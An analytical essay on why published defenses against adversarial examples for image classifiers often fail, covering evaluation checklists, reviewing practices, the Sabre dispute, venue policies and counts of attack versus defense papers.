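Tramèr and colleagues broke the defenses without new techniques, and their attacks were consistently simpler than those in the original papers. The researchers who proposed the defenses could in principle have found these attacks themselves. Carlini noted that their papers argued at length that the defenses did more than make gradient attacks fail, and he found that this was wrong. The researchers knew about the problem but did not detect it in their own work.

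Weak incentives may explain some of this, but the evaluation of asymmetrical adversarial training seems to have been a serious attempt that still missed a better attack. Researchers may not know how to test a defense well even when they have good reason to do so.

### What reviewers can ask

Reviewers had access to detailed advice by 2019. Carlini and colleagues wrote *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* for both authors and reviewers, and included a checklist of mistakes that had already ruined the evaluation of at least one defense. Several of its points translate into questions that a reviewer can answer without running any code:

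- Does the threat model assume that the attacker knows how the defense works? Authors may keep a small secret, like an encryption key, but it must be easy to replace and impossible to work out by querying the system. AI-Guardian failed on the second condition.
- Did the authors ask why existing attacks might fail on their defense, and did they design new ones? An attack used to train the model is a poor choice for testing it.
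- Had the attack finished improving? If doubling the number of steps increases its success, the reported robust accuracy is too high.
- If the defense uses randomness, does the attack succeed when the random choice is fixed? If not, the attack probably has a bug.
- Do attackers with more access do at least as well as those with less? The tests of thermometer encoding failed this check.
- Did the authors combine the results of different attacks picture by picture? Suppose two attacks each leave 60% accuracy. If they succeed on different pictures, an attacker who tries both leaves only 20%.

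Carlini and colleagues also ask authors to release their code and the trained model. In the 2018 study, rebuilding the defenses took five times as long as attacking them.

The first item on the checklist is a warning not to follow it mindlessly. An ineffective defense could pass every item, and some of the strongest defenses, including adversarial training, do not pass them all. Tramèr and colleagues explain that no fixed list can be enough, because for any attack, somebody can build a defense that stops it without being robust. They recommend that authors devote their evaluation to adaptive attacks and move other attacks to an appendix.

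Researchers can also misuse advice about testing. In their 2017 study of detectors, Carlini and Wagner included an attacker who did not know about the defense, to show that some detectors failed even then. They later regretted not making this purpose clear and asked people to stop citing the study to justify such weak tests.

The thirteen defenses give a rough idea of how much reviewers could have caught, because some of their papers contained visible warning signs. The attack used to test ME-Net did not average over the defense's randomness, and k-Winners-Take-All was not tested with a direct attack that worked without gradients. In the paper with the two checks, two versions of the same attack succeeded 8.5% and 32% of the time, though their success rates normally differ by only a few percentage points. A fourth defense, a complicated system of three neural networks, kept some of its accuracy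 even when the attacker could make unreasonably large changes.

Tramèr and colleagues found no clear warning sign in the results for a fifth defense, which detects adversarial examples by adding noise and checking how the classifier's scores change. *The Odds are Odd*, which proposed it, reported a 71.4% detection rate, but a new attack that imitated the scores of an ordinary picture always fooled the classifier and was never detected. Asymmetrical adversarial training also looked sound, and finding its flaw required a close reading of the loss function.

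A careful reviewer might therefore have questioned four of these six defenses. That is two-thirds, less than the 80% needed in the first example above, but six defenses are far too few to estimate a rate.

Carlini and colleagues thought independent re-evaluation of defenses would remain valuable even if every author followed the guide. They counted one paper re-evaluating earlier defenses for every ten that proposed new ones. Researchers have since added other aids, such as the numerical indicators that an evaluation may have failed, mentioned in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (2022).

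### The solid grey picture

Reviewers can recognize some robustness claims as mathematically impossible without knowing anything about the defense. The 2019 guide "On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness" gives the example of an attacker who may change each pixel by up to half of its full range. This attacker can turn every image into the same solid grey picture, so no classifier can do better than guessing.

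If each pixel has a value from 0 (black) to 1 (white) and the attacker can change each pixel by up to 0.5, the attacker can turn any picture into the same solid grey one by setting every pixel to 0.5. The classifier has to give this grey picture some label, say "3", which is correct only for pictures that originally showed a 3. If there are ten equally common labels, robust accuracy is therefore at most 10% for any defense.

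If the attacker can change each pixel by up to 1, they can replace the picture with any other picture, so accuracy must be 0% unless the classifier gives every picture the same label.

Researchers test defenses against changes large enough to turn a picture grey because they already know the highest accuracy a classifier could achieve on such pictures. If the measured accuracy is above that limit, the attack is not working, and the results for smaller changes are probably wrong too. Carlini and colleagues therefore recommend plotting accuracy against the size of the allowed change, and increasing that size until the attack always succeeds.

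The IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy accepted papers that violated these limits in two consecutive years, according to Carlini (2024), in *(yet another) Broken Adversarial Example Defense at IEEE S&P 2024*. Both papers used pictures of handwritten digits, which have ten labels:

- The 2023 paper reported an attack success rate of about 30% when each pixel could change by 2.5, although no pixel can change by more than 1. It also claimed robustness to an attacker who can overwrite the central 90% of the picture, which for most of these pictures contains the whole digit.
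- The 2024 paper reported more than 60% accuracy when each pixel could change by 0.5, where the limit is 10%. In another test, the classifier was right 83% of the time without an attack and 94% of the time under attack.

Carlini broke the 2024 defense by changing one line of code. The researchers who proposed it attributed the second result to their method removing noise from the pictures. Carlini replied that, if so, leaving the picture unchanged would be a stronger attack than the ones they had used, so their attacks must have been extremely weak.

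The guide had described the grey picture about five years before the 2024 conference. Reviewers could have caught the flaws in these two papers just by looking at the graphs and doing some arithmetic, so a lack of specialists in attacking defenses doesn't fully explain why they accepted the papers.

### Too few qualified reviewers

Specialists matter for less obvious flaws. If one in five reviewers who receive defense papers were qualified to judge an attack, and conferences assigned reviewers at random, a paper with four reviewers would have a 41% chance (0.8⁴) of getting no qualified reviewer. Four is about the average at ICLR in 2026. Carlini estimated that each major machine learning conference has fifty to a hundred defense papers, so about 20 to 41 of them would have no qualified reviewer. If half of the reviewers were qualified, 3 to 6 papers still would have none.

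Conferences do not assign reviewers at random, so the real numbers should be lower. At NeurIPS, reviewers say which papers they want to review, and those who feel unqualified should tell the area chair. This only works if they recognize that they are unqualified. Carlini compares the situation to a paper claiming to settle P versus NP, the most famous open problem in theoretical computer science. A reviewer who knew no theory would still be suspicious and ask for an expert. He thinks many reviewers do not realize that defending against adversarial examples is also extremely hard, so they do not ask for one.

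The amount of research has also grown. Waseda University hosts a continuation of Carlini's list of papers on adversarial examples, compiled with the help of an automatic classifier. It added 2,806 papers between September 15, 2025 and September 1, 2026, or about eight a day. The list includes both attacks and defenses, and the classifier makes some mistakes, but no reviewer could keep up with this literature.

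In 2020 Carlini blamed a shortage of qualified reviewers, but by 2024 he thought that hundreds or thousands of people could break the defenses he was criticizing. He concluded that the reviewers of the two impossible papers were either unable to do the work or too overloaded to do it properly. If he is right about the number, conferences could improve reviewing by finding these people and giving them fewer papers.

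### What conferences require

Conferences could also require adaptive attacks, but the 2026 NeurIPS reviewing guidelines and handbook do not mention them. Reviewers instead answer general questions, such as whether the experiments support the claims. The scoring scale lists "limited evaluation" as a possible flaw in a borderline accepted paper and "weak evaluation" as a possible reason to reject. A reviewer has to decide which description fits a defense paper that lacks a good adaptive attack.

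A reviewer who asks for a stronger attack may not get it. Under the NeurIPS handbook, area chairs should focus authors on the most important questions and away from unreasonable requests for more experiments. Authors may report new results in their replies, but the decision is still based on the original submission. A specific request, such as averaging over the defense's random choices, is much easier to meet in the short reply period than a general demand for stronger attacks.

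Security conferences have more specific rules. USENIX requires a threat model, but neither its 2027 call for papers nor its page on machine learning submissions mentions adaptive evaluation. The call gives authors three days after the deadline to upload their code, which they may not change afterward, so reviewers can examine the version that the paper describes.

ACM CCS's *Call for Papers* for 2026 requires papers on the security of machine learning to include a threat model and link their evaluation to it. The rule does not mention adaptive attacks, but a reviewer could reasonably use it to demand one if the threat model includes an attacker who knows the defense. Reviewers may also reject a paper if they need its code to judge a central claim and the authors neither provide it nor give a convincing reason for withholding it.

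Reviewers at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy can accept a defense and record their doubts in the statement published with the paper. Under the 2026 rules, a supervising reviewer removes a concern if the authors resolve it in time. Authors can also present new results during discussion with reviewers if these help answer an open question. These rules give reviewers an alternative to rejecting a defense whose tests are good but incomplete.

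Authors had widely adopted adaptive attacks by 2020, although NeurIPS still has no written rule about them. They probably did so because of papers that broke earlier defenses, published advice and reviewers' requests. Because these expectations are informal, authors can't know in advance how much testing will satisfy their reviewers, and some researchers complain that reviewers now reject defenses on suspicion alone.

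Reviewers could in theory use AI agents to attack the defenses they review for a few dollars per defense, but confidentiality rules restrict this. NeurIPS prohibits reviewers from sharing a submission or its code with any language model it has not approved. In a 2026 experiment, it planned to provide a model that reviewers could use for some of their papers. ACM CCS prohibits reviewers from uploading any part of a submission, including code, to public AI services.

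A conference could require authors to run a standard attack agent on their own code and report the result. Neither NeurIPS nor USENIX requires this. It would catch some careless evaluations with little extra work for reviewers, but authors could adjust a defense until that particular agent failed, so reviewers would still have to consider whether a different attack might work.

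## What happens after a published defense is broken

Weak tests and overloaded reviewers let many flawed defenses into conferences, so other researchers often find the flaws after publication. By custom, they usually tell the researchers who proposed the defense, give them a chance to reply, and post a paper about the attack on arXiv, a website where researchers share papers without waiting for peer review. They may also submit that paper to a conference. The original paper usually stays in the proceedings without a warning to readers.

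### Telling the proposers

People who find a flaw in software commonly tell its maker before they tell the public, so that the maker can fix it before criminals use it, a custom called responsible disclosure. Tramèr and colleagues followed it in their 2020 study by contacting the researchers behind every defense before publishing. They also released the code for every attack so that anyone could check it.

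Giving a defense's proposers early notice of a break mainly helps catch the attackers' mistakes. The proposers know their own code best and can see whether someone has attacked the defense with the wrong settings or rebuilt it incorrectly. A flaw in a web browser can put millions of people at risk, but most published image defenses have few users, so delaying publication of a break rarely protects anybody.

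One of the best-known breaks contained such a mistake. In 2018, Athalye and colleagues reported breaking several defenses, including Stochastic Activation Pruning, which randomly switches off some of a model's internal values. They had tested their own reconstruction of it, and the *Erratum Concerning the Obfuscated Gradients Attack on Stochastic Activation Pruning* (2020) reported an error that made the reconstruction weaker than the real defense. The 2018 attack does not work against the correct version, but a modified attack still cuts the defended model's accuracy to 0.1%, so the conclusion that the defense can be broken still holds.

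A similar dispute concerned a defense by Stanislav Fort and Balaji Lakshminarayanan that combines a model's answers at several image resolutions. Other researchers attacked it in 2024 and concluded that it was not robust. Fort (2025), in *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles*, replied that a bug in their code let the attacker change each color value by up to 160 steps out of 256, when the limit was supposed to be 8. Changes that large can turn any picture solid grey, so researchers can learn very little about a defense from an attack that uses them.

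Fort, who had helped design the defense, found that it kept some robustness when the attack obeyed the limit on changes to each picture. He had an interest in the result, and "some" robustness could be much less than originally claimed, but the attackers did revise their claims. They could have caught the bug with about one line of code that measured the largest difference between each original picture and its altered copy.

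### The Sabre dispute

Researchers whose defense is broken can also respond by changing it. *Sabre* (Diallo and Patras, 2024) presented a defense that filters noise out of an image and then reconstructs the image with a neural network. The IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy accepted the paper for its 2024 meeting, although it contained accuracy figures that simple arithmetic shows to be impossible.

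Carlini found the cause in the code for the paper's own tests. When computing gradients, the test attack treated the filtering step as if it changed nothing, which helps only when the step's real gradient is useless. Carlini changed one line so that the attack used the real gradient, and accuracy fell to 0%, as he reports in *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses* (2024).

When Carlini contacted Diallo and Patras, they replied that their first code release was incomplete and provided a new one. He did not object to that, since people often introduce bugs when they tidy code for release. But the new version also had a component that the paper did not describe. By his account, they said it was not fundamental to the method and that they had left it out of the paper because conference papers have limited space.

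Carlini replied that the two claims could not both be true. If the defense works without the component, the first version should have survived his attack. If it needs the component, the paper should have described it. This argument is hard to answer. Sabre is nineteen pages long in the proceedings, so it probably had room to describe a component the defense needed.

The new version failed anyway, because its tests contained the opposite mistake. The code now rounded the image's pixel values, which leaves an attacker with no useful gradient. Here it was appropriate to treat the rounding as if it changed nothing, but the test attack did not do so. Carlini added this trick in one line of code and broke the defense again.

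Diallo and Patras then told Carlini that the defense needed a further adjustment for one of the image datasets in their paper. Over six weeks, he emailed them six times to ask for the code, a description of the change or the place in the paper that explained it, but received none of these. He then appealed to the program chairs, who oversee the symposium's paper selection. After several exchanges, they had not obtained the information either.

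On May 6, 2024, two weeks before the symposium, Carlini published his attack and an account of the dispute. Three weeks later the team sent him the new code, which differed from the previous version by about 300 lines. The paper described none of the changes. When Carlini disabled one line, the defense failed a third time.

The explanations that Diallo and Patras gave come from Carlini, who was a party to the dispute. The technical facts are easier to check because he published his first two changes in full. Besides the defense's failure, he complained that each new version made him start again, since an attacker can test only a defense that somebody has specified.

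The paper is still in the symposium's proceedings, and Diallo also gave a talk about it there. A website with machine-written reviews of conference talks calls the defense in Diallo and Patras's talk "genuinely impactful and well-engineered" and does not mention the breaks. The website is a minor source, but people who read only the original paper could easily form the same opinion. The symposium publishes reviewers' concerns with each paper, but reviewers write these before publication, so they cannot cover later attacks.

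### Why a break earns little credit

Carlini had by then broken more than thirty published defenses. He thought many other people could do the same, and was surprised that dozens of them were not racing to break each new defense at a leading conference. To encourage them, he promised to buy dinner for anyone who sent him a successful attack on such a defense before he posted his own on arXiv. The offer covered defenses against adversarial examples at four security conferences. He excluded machine learning conferences because they publish too many of them.

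A simple attack may earn little credit from a conference, because reviewers look for new ideas. When Tramèr and colleagues submitted their study of thirteen defenses to NeurIPS, one reviewer counted it as a weakness that existing techniques had broken the defenses, and questioned how much the study added to earlier work with the same message. Another reviewer, who had published widely on security, thought the study was important because it showed the low quality of the defenses that conferences were accepting.

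In a reply that NeurIPS published, Tramèr and colleagues called their use of existing techniques a strength. They argued that new attacks would have given the false impression that researchers lacked the tools to test defenses properly. Even with this argument, the reviewers needed several rounds of discussion before they agreed that the paper had value, according to the area chair's summary of the decision. The paper also had lessons for anyone designing a test. A paper that used a known attack to break only one of the defenses would have had a much weaker answer to the objection that its techniques were not new.

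Break papers do better when they explain something general. In *DiffBreak* (NeurIPS 2025), Kassis, Hengartner and Yu broke a popular family of defenses that use an image generator to clean a picture before classifying it. To explain why the approach fails, they proved that an attack on such a system mostly acts on the generator, not the classifier. They also traced the defenses' apparent robustness to incorrect gradients and poor testing.

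Publishing a break can also hurt the researcher who does it. Several people Carlini respected tried to talk him out of writing about Sabre, and he did not expect to make any friends by writing about it. He was already well known, so he had less to lose than a doctoral student would, because the people whose work a student criticizes may later review the student's papers or applications.

### The proposal for a refutations track

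Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that machine learning conferences should solve this problem with a "Refutations and Critiques" track, where researchers could publish peer-reviewed corrections of earlier work. NeurIPS published the proposal in its 2025 track for position papers. That track accepted 40 of the 496 papers that remained after withdrawals and initial checks, or about 8%, a lower rate than NeurIPS's other tracks (NeurIPS, 2025). The main track accepted 5,290 of 21,575 papers, or 24.5%, according to NeurIPS's *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025).

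The proposal starts from the observation that journals can retract papers or publish corrections beside them, while the largest machine learning conferences generally have no way to attach a correction and no editorial board that can remove a flawed paper after acceptance. These conferences also cannot force researchers to withdraw a paper, and researchers seldom do so voluntarily, even when they admit a mistake. ICLR allows public comments on submissions, but few people see them and no independent expert checks them.

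Schaeffer and colleagues give several examples of errors that stayed in the literature or received little attention:

- In 2022, ICML gave an award to a paper claiming that a way of condensing training data protects privacy. Carlini and two coauthors replied that the method protected privacy no better than a naive alternative, and that one assumption in the proof was stronger than the result it was meant to prove.
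- Doc2Vec, a method for representing documents as lists of numbers, has nearly 14,000 citations. One of the paper's two authors has said publicly that the other's results were not reproducible, but readers have to piece this together from scattered comments online.
- One researcher found that a new training algorithm had beaten a standard one only because the standard one had poor settings. He described this on Twitter and never wrote a paper, because he thought the research community would not value it.
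- A published critique of a well-known paper on adversarial examples has 2% as many citations as the paper itself.

These cases show that errors can persist, but not how often they do. Schaeffer and colleagues chose them to support an argument, and acknowledge relying on anecdotes and personal experience because peer-reviewed evidence is scarce. They do not count how many sound critiques conferences reject. The citation figure is also hard to interpret, since far more researchers need to cite an influential paper than a critique of it.

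Their track would have its own reviewing rules. Reviewers would check whether the criticized researchers knew of the objections and had a chance to answer. The conference would link each critique to the original paper. Critics could also spend much longer on a paper than its original reviewers, who had only a few weeks. Schaeffer and colleagues compare the idea to NeurIPS's datasets and benchmarks track, created in 2021 partly because researchers had too little incentive to publish such work.

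The track would also accept critiques that don't break a defense. In 2020, Carlini criticized InstaHide, a method for hiding private pictures in training data, because its proposers never defined "private". Without a definition, nobody could show that the method failed to meet it. A paper making only this point would not break InstaHide, but it could still be useful.

One objection to a separate track for critiques is that conferences already publish important refutations. ICML published the 2018 study by Athalye and colleagues, and NeurIPS gave an award to a 2021 paper showing that many reported advances in reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) were not real improvements. Schaeffer and colleagues reply that critiques are harder to get accepted, because many reviewers do not care about the criticized work and a few have ties to the people who did it. This seems plausible, but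 a separate track might also give main-track reviewers a reason to send critiques there.

Other critics might worry that a track for refutations would attract trivial complaints or organized campaigns against well-known researchers. Refutations could also be wrong, and Schaeffer and colleagues cite the attack on Fort's defense as an example. Schaeffer and colleagues would rely on strict review and on replies from the criticized researchers. Fort's case supports this approach, because one of the defense's designers documented the bug.

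The proposed rules would still leave out many breaks. Reviewers would judge a critique partly by how influential the criticized work is, and most defense papers have little influence, especially soon after publication. Sabre was still new when Carlini broke it. In such cases, conferences would probably help more by linking the original paper to a short attack report after someone had checked that the attack worked and stayed within the threat model. This would correct the record without treating every break as a major contribution.

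### What NeurIPS changed in 2026

NeurIPS did not adopt a refutations track for 2026, but it created two other routes for papers about things that do not work. One is the Negative Results paper type in its main track. Researchers choose a paper's type when they submit it, reviewers apply the standards for that type, and nobody can change the type afterwards.

NeurIPS asks that a paper about a failure show that the failure is surprising and important, and analyze it in more depth, such as with a proof or careful experiments that test an explanation. The paper does not need to include a solution. NeurIPS (2026) gives two examples, neither of which attacks a defense. One proves that several definitions of fairness cannot all hold at once, and the other shows that the usual explanations for why neural networks work on new data were inadequate.

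*DiffBreak* might have qualified, because it contradicted a common belief about a whole family of defenses. An attack on one new defense usually would not qualify, for the same reasons that rule out most researchers who break their own defenses.

The other route is a track for reproducibility studies, which check whether published results hold up. NeurIPS formed it by absorbing the Machine Learning Reproducibility Challenge. NeurIPS's *Call for Reproducibility Papers* (2026) requires studies to be accepted first by *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* (TMLR), a journal that accepts papers year-round, between June 20, 2025 and September 30, 2026. The organizers then check that each paper fits the track. Researchers present the chosen papers at the conference in Sydney, held from December 6 to 13, but the papers do not appear in the NeurIPS proceedings.

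A break paper fits this track imperfectly. Rerunning a defense's original test code may reproduce the published numbers exactly, because the flaw is in the test. The track also welcomes studies of whether a claim holds more generally, which could include a stronger attack. But it accepts only studies of papers published in leading machine learning conferences and journals in 2025 or later, so Sabre, which appeared at a security conference in 2024, is too old and probably in the wrong field.

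The table compares the routes open to a break paper at NeurIPS in 2026.

| Route | What NeurIPS asks for | Difficulty for a paper that breaks one defense |
|---|---|---|
| Main track, General | Sound work that others can use; new insights from testing existing methods count as original | A known attack on a little-used defense may offer few insights |
| Main track, Negative Results | A surprising result on an important question, with deeper analysis | Researchers already expect most new defenses to fail |
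| Evaluations and Datasets | Insights about evaluation that apply widely | One failed test may not have a wider lesson |
| Reproducibility | A study that TMLR has accepted, on work published since 2025 | Older papers, and probably those from security conferences, do not qualify |

The General type may be the best choice for many break papers because its guidelines address the objection that Tramèr and colleagues faced in 2020. NeurIPS now tells reviewers that originality does not require an entirely new method, and that new insight from evaluating existing methods is equally valuable.

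The requirement to publish in TMLR first adds months, but it gives critics another set of reviewers. The journal already supplies many papers to the conference. In 2026, 64 of the 88 papers in the separate NeurIPS track for journal papers came from TMLR (NeurIPS, 2026).

### The limit on arXiv submissions

Since October 1, 2026, arXiv has limited each person to two new submissions per calendar month, with no more than three active at a time. Boboris (2026) announced the rule for arXiv in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* and called it a stopgap while the site adapts to AI-assisted papers. Monthly submissions had risen from 20,569 in September 2024 to 40,363 in September 2026, and volunteers do much of the screening.

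arXiv is particularly concerned about "thin" papers, which have a narrow subject and little content, and "salami" papers, which each report one slice of a single study (闻乐, 2026). A short report that breaks a single defense could easily look thin to a moderator who does not know the field. A rejected submission still counts toward the monthly limit (Avasthi, 2026).

If Tramèr and colleagues had written a separate paper about each of the thirteen defenses they broke, one person would now need seven months to post them all under the submission limit. The limit applies only to the person who submits a paper, not to every coauthor, so the four researchers could finish in two months by taking turns. telescoper (2026), who writes the astronomy blog In the Dark, expects large collaborations to get around the limit this way.

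Updates to an existing paper do not count toward the two submissions, so the rule would not have stopped Carlini from adding Sabre's third break to the paper he had already posted. The rule matters most for someone who works alone and uses AI agents to break many defenses quickly. That person now has a good reason to combine the results into one paper, which may produce more general lessons. But the title may no longer name each defense, so someone searching for a particular one is less likely to learn that it has been broken.

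Avasthi mainly complains that how much science people can record each month now depends on how much time volunteer moderators have. The effect on break papers is probably small, since researchers can still publish an attack on a blog or beside its code, as Carlini did with his account of Sabre, though other researchers are less likely to find or cite such posts. An earlier arXiv rule required computer science review articles and position papers to pass peer review first. The Decoder reports that this rule does not affect ordinary research papers, so a paper presenting a new attack is exempt, but a survey of old attacks may not be.

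### Contests that pay both sides

A contest can reward a successful attack even when the attack contains no new idea. *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* (Brown, Carlini and colleagues, 2018) proposed a contest that would pay both defenders and attackers. Defenders would submit a program that decides whether a picture shows a bird or a bicycle. The program would be allowed to decline to answer, but not to give a confident wrong answer.

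Attackers would get the program, its code and its training code, and could submit any picture. There would be no limit on how much they changed it, so nobody could dispute whether an attack had exceeded a limit. An attack would succeed if human judges unanimously agreed that the picture clearly showed a bird or a bicycle and the program confidently chose the other. Defenders could appeal if they thought the picture was ambiguous.

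A review board would choose promising defenses every few weeks and attach a small prize to each. The first team to break a defense would win its prize, and teams that broke it in the same week would share the prize. Half of the pool would fund these prizes, and the other half would go to the first defense that survived 90 days after the board selected it.

Several of the rules address problems that also arise with published defenses. A new entry would have to withstand every picture from earlier successful attacks, to prevent a team from resubmitting a weak defense with small changes. The board would reject code that was deliberately hard to read or exceptionally hard to run. The organizers would publish all attacks each week, so failures would become public within days. People associated with the contest could not win prizes.

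The payments would still favor attackers. If the pool were $100,000 and a new defense had a 1% chance of surviving for 90 days, the defenders could expect an average of $500 from the main prize, which is very little for months of work, while an attacker might win a small prize in an afternoon. Brown and colleagues considered smaller prizes for defenses that lasted less than 90 days, which would help reduce this difference.

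Before opening the paid contest, the organizers ran a warm-up against three fixed attacks to test their systems. They planned to start the two-sided stage only after researchers had clearly beaten those attacks. They had not yet decided how much money to offer and were still asking for comments on the rules. The later competition that Nasr and colleagues used in their 2025 study offered money only to attackers.

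## Do venues favor attack papers over defense papers?

Contest organizers can choose how much to pay attackers and defenders, while the main reward at a conference is an accepted paper. Zhang bases the complaint about the field's incentives mainly on a count released in May 2026, in which published attack papers outnumber defense papers. It is much harder to tell whether conferences caused the difference.

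### Zhang's count

Zhang classified the papers cited in 16 "systematization of knowledge" (SoK) papers, which organize the existing research on a security topic. Zhang labeled each cited paper by hand, using its title and the SoK paper's description of it, and checked the abstract if those left any doubt. Papers that improve or evaluate known attacks count as attack papers, and those that present detection methods or mathematical proofs of robustness count as defense papers. Zhang set aside surveys, benchmarks and papers with no dominant contribution.

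After removing duplicates, Zhang had 644 attack papers and 518 defense papers, or 1.24 attack papers for every defense paper. The ratio varied widely between venues:

| Venue | Attack papers per defense paper |
|---|---|
| **All security venues** (189 attack, 90 defense) | 2.10 |
| USENIX Security | 3.50 |
| IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy | 3.00 |
| Network and Distributed System Security Symposium (NDSS) | 2.33 |
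| ACM CCS | 1.95 |
| **All AI venues** (332 attack, 297 defense) | 1.12 |
| ICLR | 0.95 |
| ICML | 0.84 |
| NeurIPS | 0.82 |
| AAAI, a general AI conference | 0.71 |
| CVPR, a computer vision conference | 4.64 |
| ICCV, a computer vision conference | 10.00 |
| ECCV, a computer vision conference | 17.00 |

The three largest machine learning conferences all had slightly more defense papers than attack papers, so they are exceptions to any general preference for attacks. Attack papers outnumber defense papers across AI venues as a whole because of the computer vision conferences. ECCV's ratio of exactly 17 attack papers per defense paper suggests that the count included very few ECCV defense papers, perhaps only one. The remaining papers, which are preprints or appeared elsewhere, include 123 attacks and 131 defenses.

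Attack papers began to outnumber defense papers around 2016, and the gap was largest in 2021. It narrowed after 2022, but Zhang does not treat this as a real change, because SoK papers take time to write and cite few recent papers.

Zhang also counted the papers cited in other surveys and reports an average of 2.15 attack papers per defense paper. This average is too high for the surveys as a whole. The appendix lists 24 surveys, three of which have a count only for defenses, but the average includes only the 15 for which Zhang calculated a ratio. It leaves out a survey on machine unlearning (making a model forget some of its training data) that cites 14 attack papers and 68 defense papers.

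Averaging ratios also exaggerates the difference. If one survey cites 20 attack papers and 10 defense papers, and another cites 10 and 20, their ratios are 2 and 0.5, which average 1.25, although together they cite 30 of each. The counts in Zhang's appendix total 878 attack papers and 557 defense papers, or about 1.6 to 1.

### How much two SoK papers matter

Zhang writes that 11 of the 16 SoK papers cite more attacks than defenses, but the appendix table shows 12. This small mistake understates Zhang's case. A bigger problem is that the overall ratio depends heavily on two of the papers.

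One is about black-box attacks, in which the attacker cannot see the model's internals. It cites 172 attack papers and 5 defense papers. The other is about certified robustness, the kind of defense that comes with a mathematical proof, and cites 19 attack papers and 162 defense papers. The appendix makes it possible to recalculate the ratio without either of them:

| SoK papers included | Attack | Defense | Ratio |
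|---|---|---|---|
| All 16 | 787 | 563 | 1.40 |
| Without black-box attacks | 615 | 558 | 1.10 |
| Without certified robustness | 768 | 401 | 1.92 |
| Without either | 596 | 396 | 1.51 |

The first row is higher than Zhang's 1.24 because these totals count a paper once for each SoK paper that cites it. Attack papers lead in every row, so the direction of the result is fairly stable, but the lead could be 10% or 92% depending on whether somebody happened to write one particular SoK paper.

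Zhang notices that SoK papers about an attack mostly cite attacks and those about a defensive method mostly cite defenses. The total therefore depends on which topics have SoK papers. It also depends on what Zhang counts as an attack. Tools that stop facial recognition systems from identifying people count as attacks because they defeat the system, although people use them to protect their privacy. The SoK paper on these tools cites 48 attack papers and 13 defense papers.

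The papers cited in surveys aren't a random sample of the papers that researchers write or submit. Survey writers choose the work that best explains the topic, and older papers have had more time to become standard references. Many rejected papers never appear in a survey. Zhang acknowledges that the count may reflect how surveys represent the field, and suggests repeating it on a larger, independent collection of papers.

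### Counts of whole conferences

Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) avoided this problem in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* by examining all 88 papers on attacks against machine learning, or defenses against them, that the four security conferences Zhang lists published from 2019 to 2021. Of these papers, 72% focused on attacks and 28% on defenses, or about 2.6 to 1. This is close to Zhang's figures for the same conferences, so the conferences' lean toward attacks is probably not just a result of which papers surveys cite.

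*Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* (2024) includes a smaller count of papers on evasion, in which an attacker changes an input so that a trained model makes a mistake. In 2023, USENIX Security and the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy accepted 21 attack papers and 4 defense papers on evasion. That is more than 5 to 1, but the count covers only one kind of attack at two conferences in one year. With two fewer attack papers and two more defense papers, the ratio would have been about 3 to 1.

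The balance is different at machine learning conferences, where defense papers outnumber attack papers. *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision* (2021) reviewed more than 400 papers from six leading computer vision and machine learning venues over three years. About 74% of the papers at the machine learning venues were about defenses, compared with 40% at the computer vision venues. Even if all the other papers were attacks, there would be at most about 0.35 attack papers per defense paper in machine learning and 1.5 in computer vision.

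This earlier survey, like Zhang's count, shows that vision conferences publish relatively more attacks, but the difference is much smaller than Zhang's ratios of 4.64 to 17 suggest. The two counts cover different years, which may explain part of the gap. The SoK paper on black-box attacks may explain more of it, since researchers have developed many of these attacks on image classifiers and published them at vision conferences.

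### Why published papers cannot reveal a preference

A conference may publish more attack papers than defense papers because it prefers them or because it receives more of them. We can't tell which from the published papers alone. For example, three hypothetical conferences that each publish 75 attack papers and 25 defense papers could have very different preferences, depending on how many of each they received.

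| Conference | Attack papers submitted | Accepted | Defense papers submitted | Accepted | Which type is more likely to get in? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 300 | 75 (25%) | 100 | 25 (25%) | Neither |
| B | 200 | 75 (37.5%) | 200 | 25 (12.5%) | Attack, by a factor of 3 |
| C | 600 | 75 (12.5%) | 100 | 25 (25%) | Defense, by a factor of 2 |

In general, the ratio of published attack papers to published defense papers is the product of two other ratios:

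published ratio = (attack submissions ÷ defense submissions) × (attack acceptance rate ÷ defense acceptance rate)

Apruzzese and colleagues' 2.6 to 1 ratio could mean that the four security conferences received 2.6 times as many attack papers and accepted both types at the same rate, or that they received equal numbers and accepted attack papers 2.6 times as often. Zhang's ratio for papers cited in surveys also depends on how often survey writers cite each type.

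Real conference statistics can mislead in the same way. At NDSS 2025, the security of machine learning and AI was the most common topic among both accepted and rejected papers. The conference received a great many papers on this topic, so looking only at accepted papers could wrongly suggest that it favored the topic.

Acceptance rates alone would not settle whether venues favor attack papers. If researchers expect reviewers to be hard on defenses, they may submit only their best ones. Reviewers might then accept defense and attack papers at the same rate while holding defenses to a higher standard. A convincing study would need both acceptance rates and a separate measure of paper quality.

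### What ICLR's records show

ICLR is the best source of acceptance rates because it publishes rejected submissions as well as accepted ones. In *Learning representations of learning representations*, González-Márquez and Kobak (2024) collected the abstracts and decisions for all of the roughly 24,000 submissions from 2017 to 2024, and note that no other top machine learning conference makes all its submissions public. A researcher could label the attack and defense papers in this collection and compare their acceptance rates, but nobody appears to have published such a comparison.

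The closest evidence comes from *What Have We Learned from OpenReview?* (Wang, Peng and colleagues, 2021), which used software to sort the 2,558 ICLR 2020 submissions into 99 groups with similar wording. The group on black-box adversarial attacks had the highest acceptance rate, at 53.33%, compared with 26.5% for all submissions.

How strongly this supports Zhang depends on the number of papers in the group, which Wang and colleagues don't report. The smallest group that could have this rate has 15 papers, 8 of them accepted. If every paper had a 26.5% chance of acceptance, a group of 15 would have at least 8 acceptances about 2.5% of the time, so luck alone would produce about two such groups among 99 of that size. If the group had 30 papers and 16 acceptances, the chance would be only about 0.2%, and luck would be a poor explanation.

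Wang and colleagues also ranked their groups by acceptance rate, and the larger group on adversarial machine learning as a whole came 31st. Judging by the rates they give for the groups just above and below it, its acceptance rate was between 27.27% and 31.58%, only slightly above the conference average. This group includes the papers on black-box attacks, so the rest of it, which presumably includes most defenses, must have had a lower rate. The rest also includes other kinds of attack paper, so this isn't a comparison of attacks with defenses.

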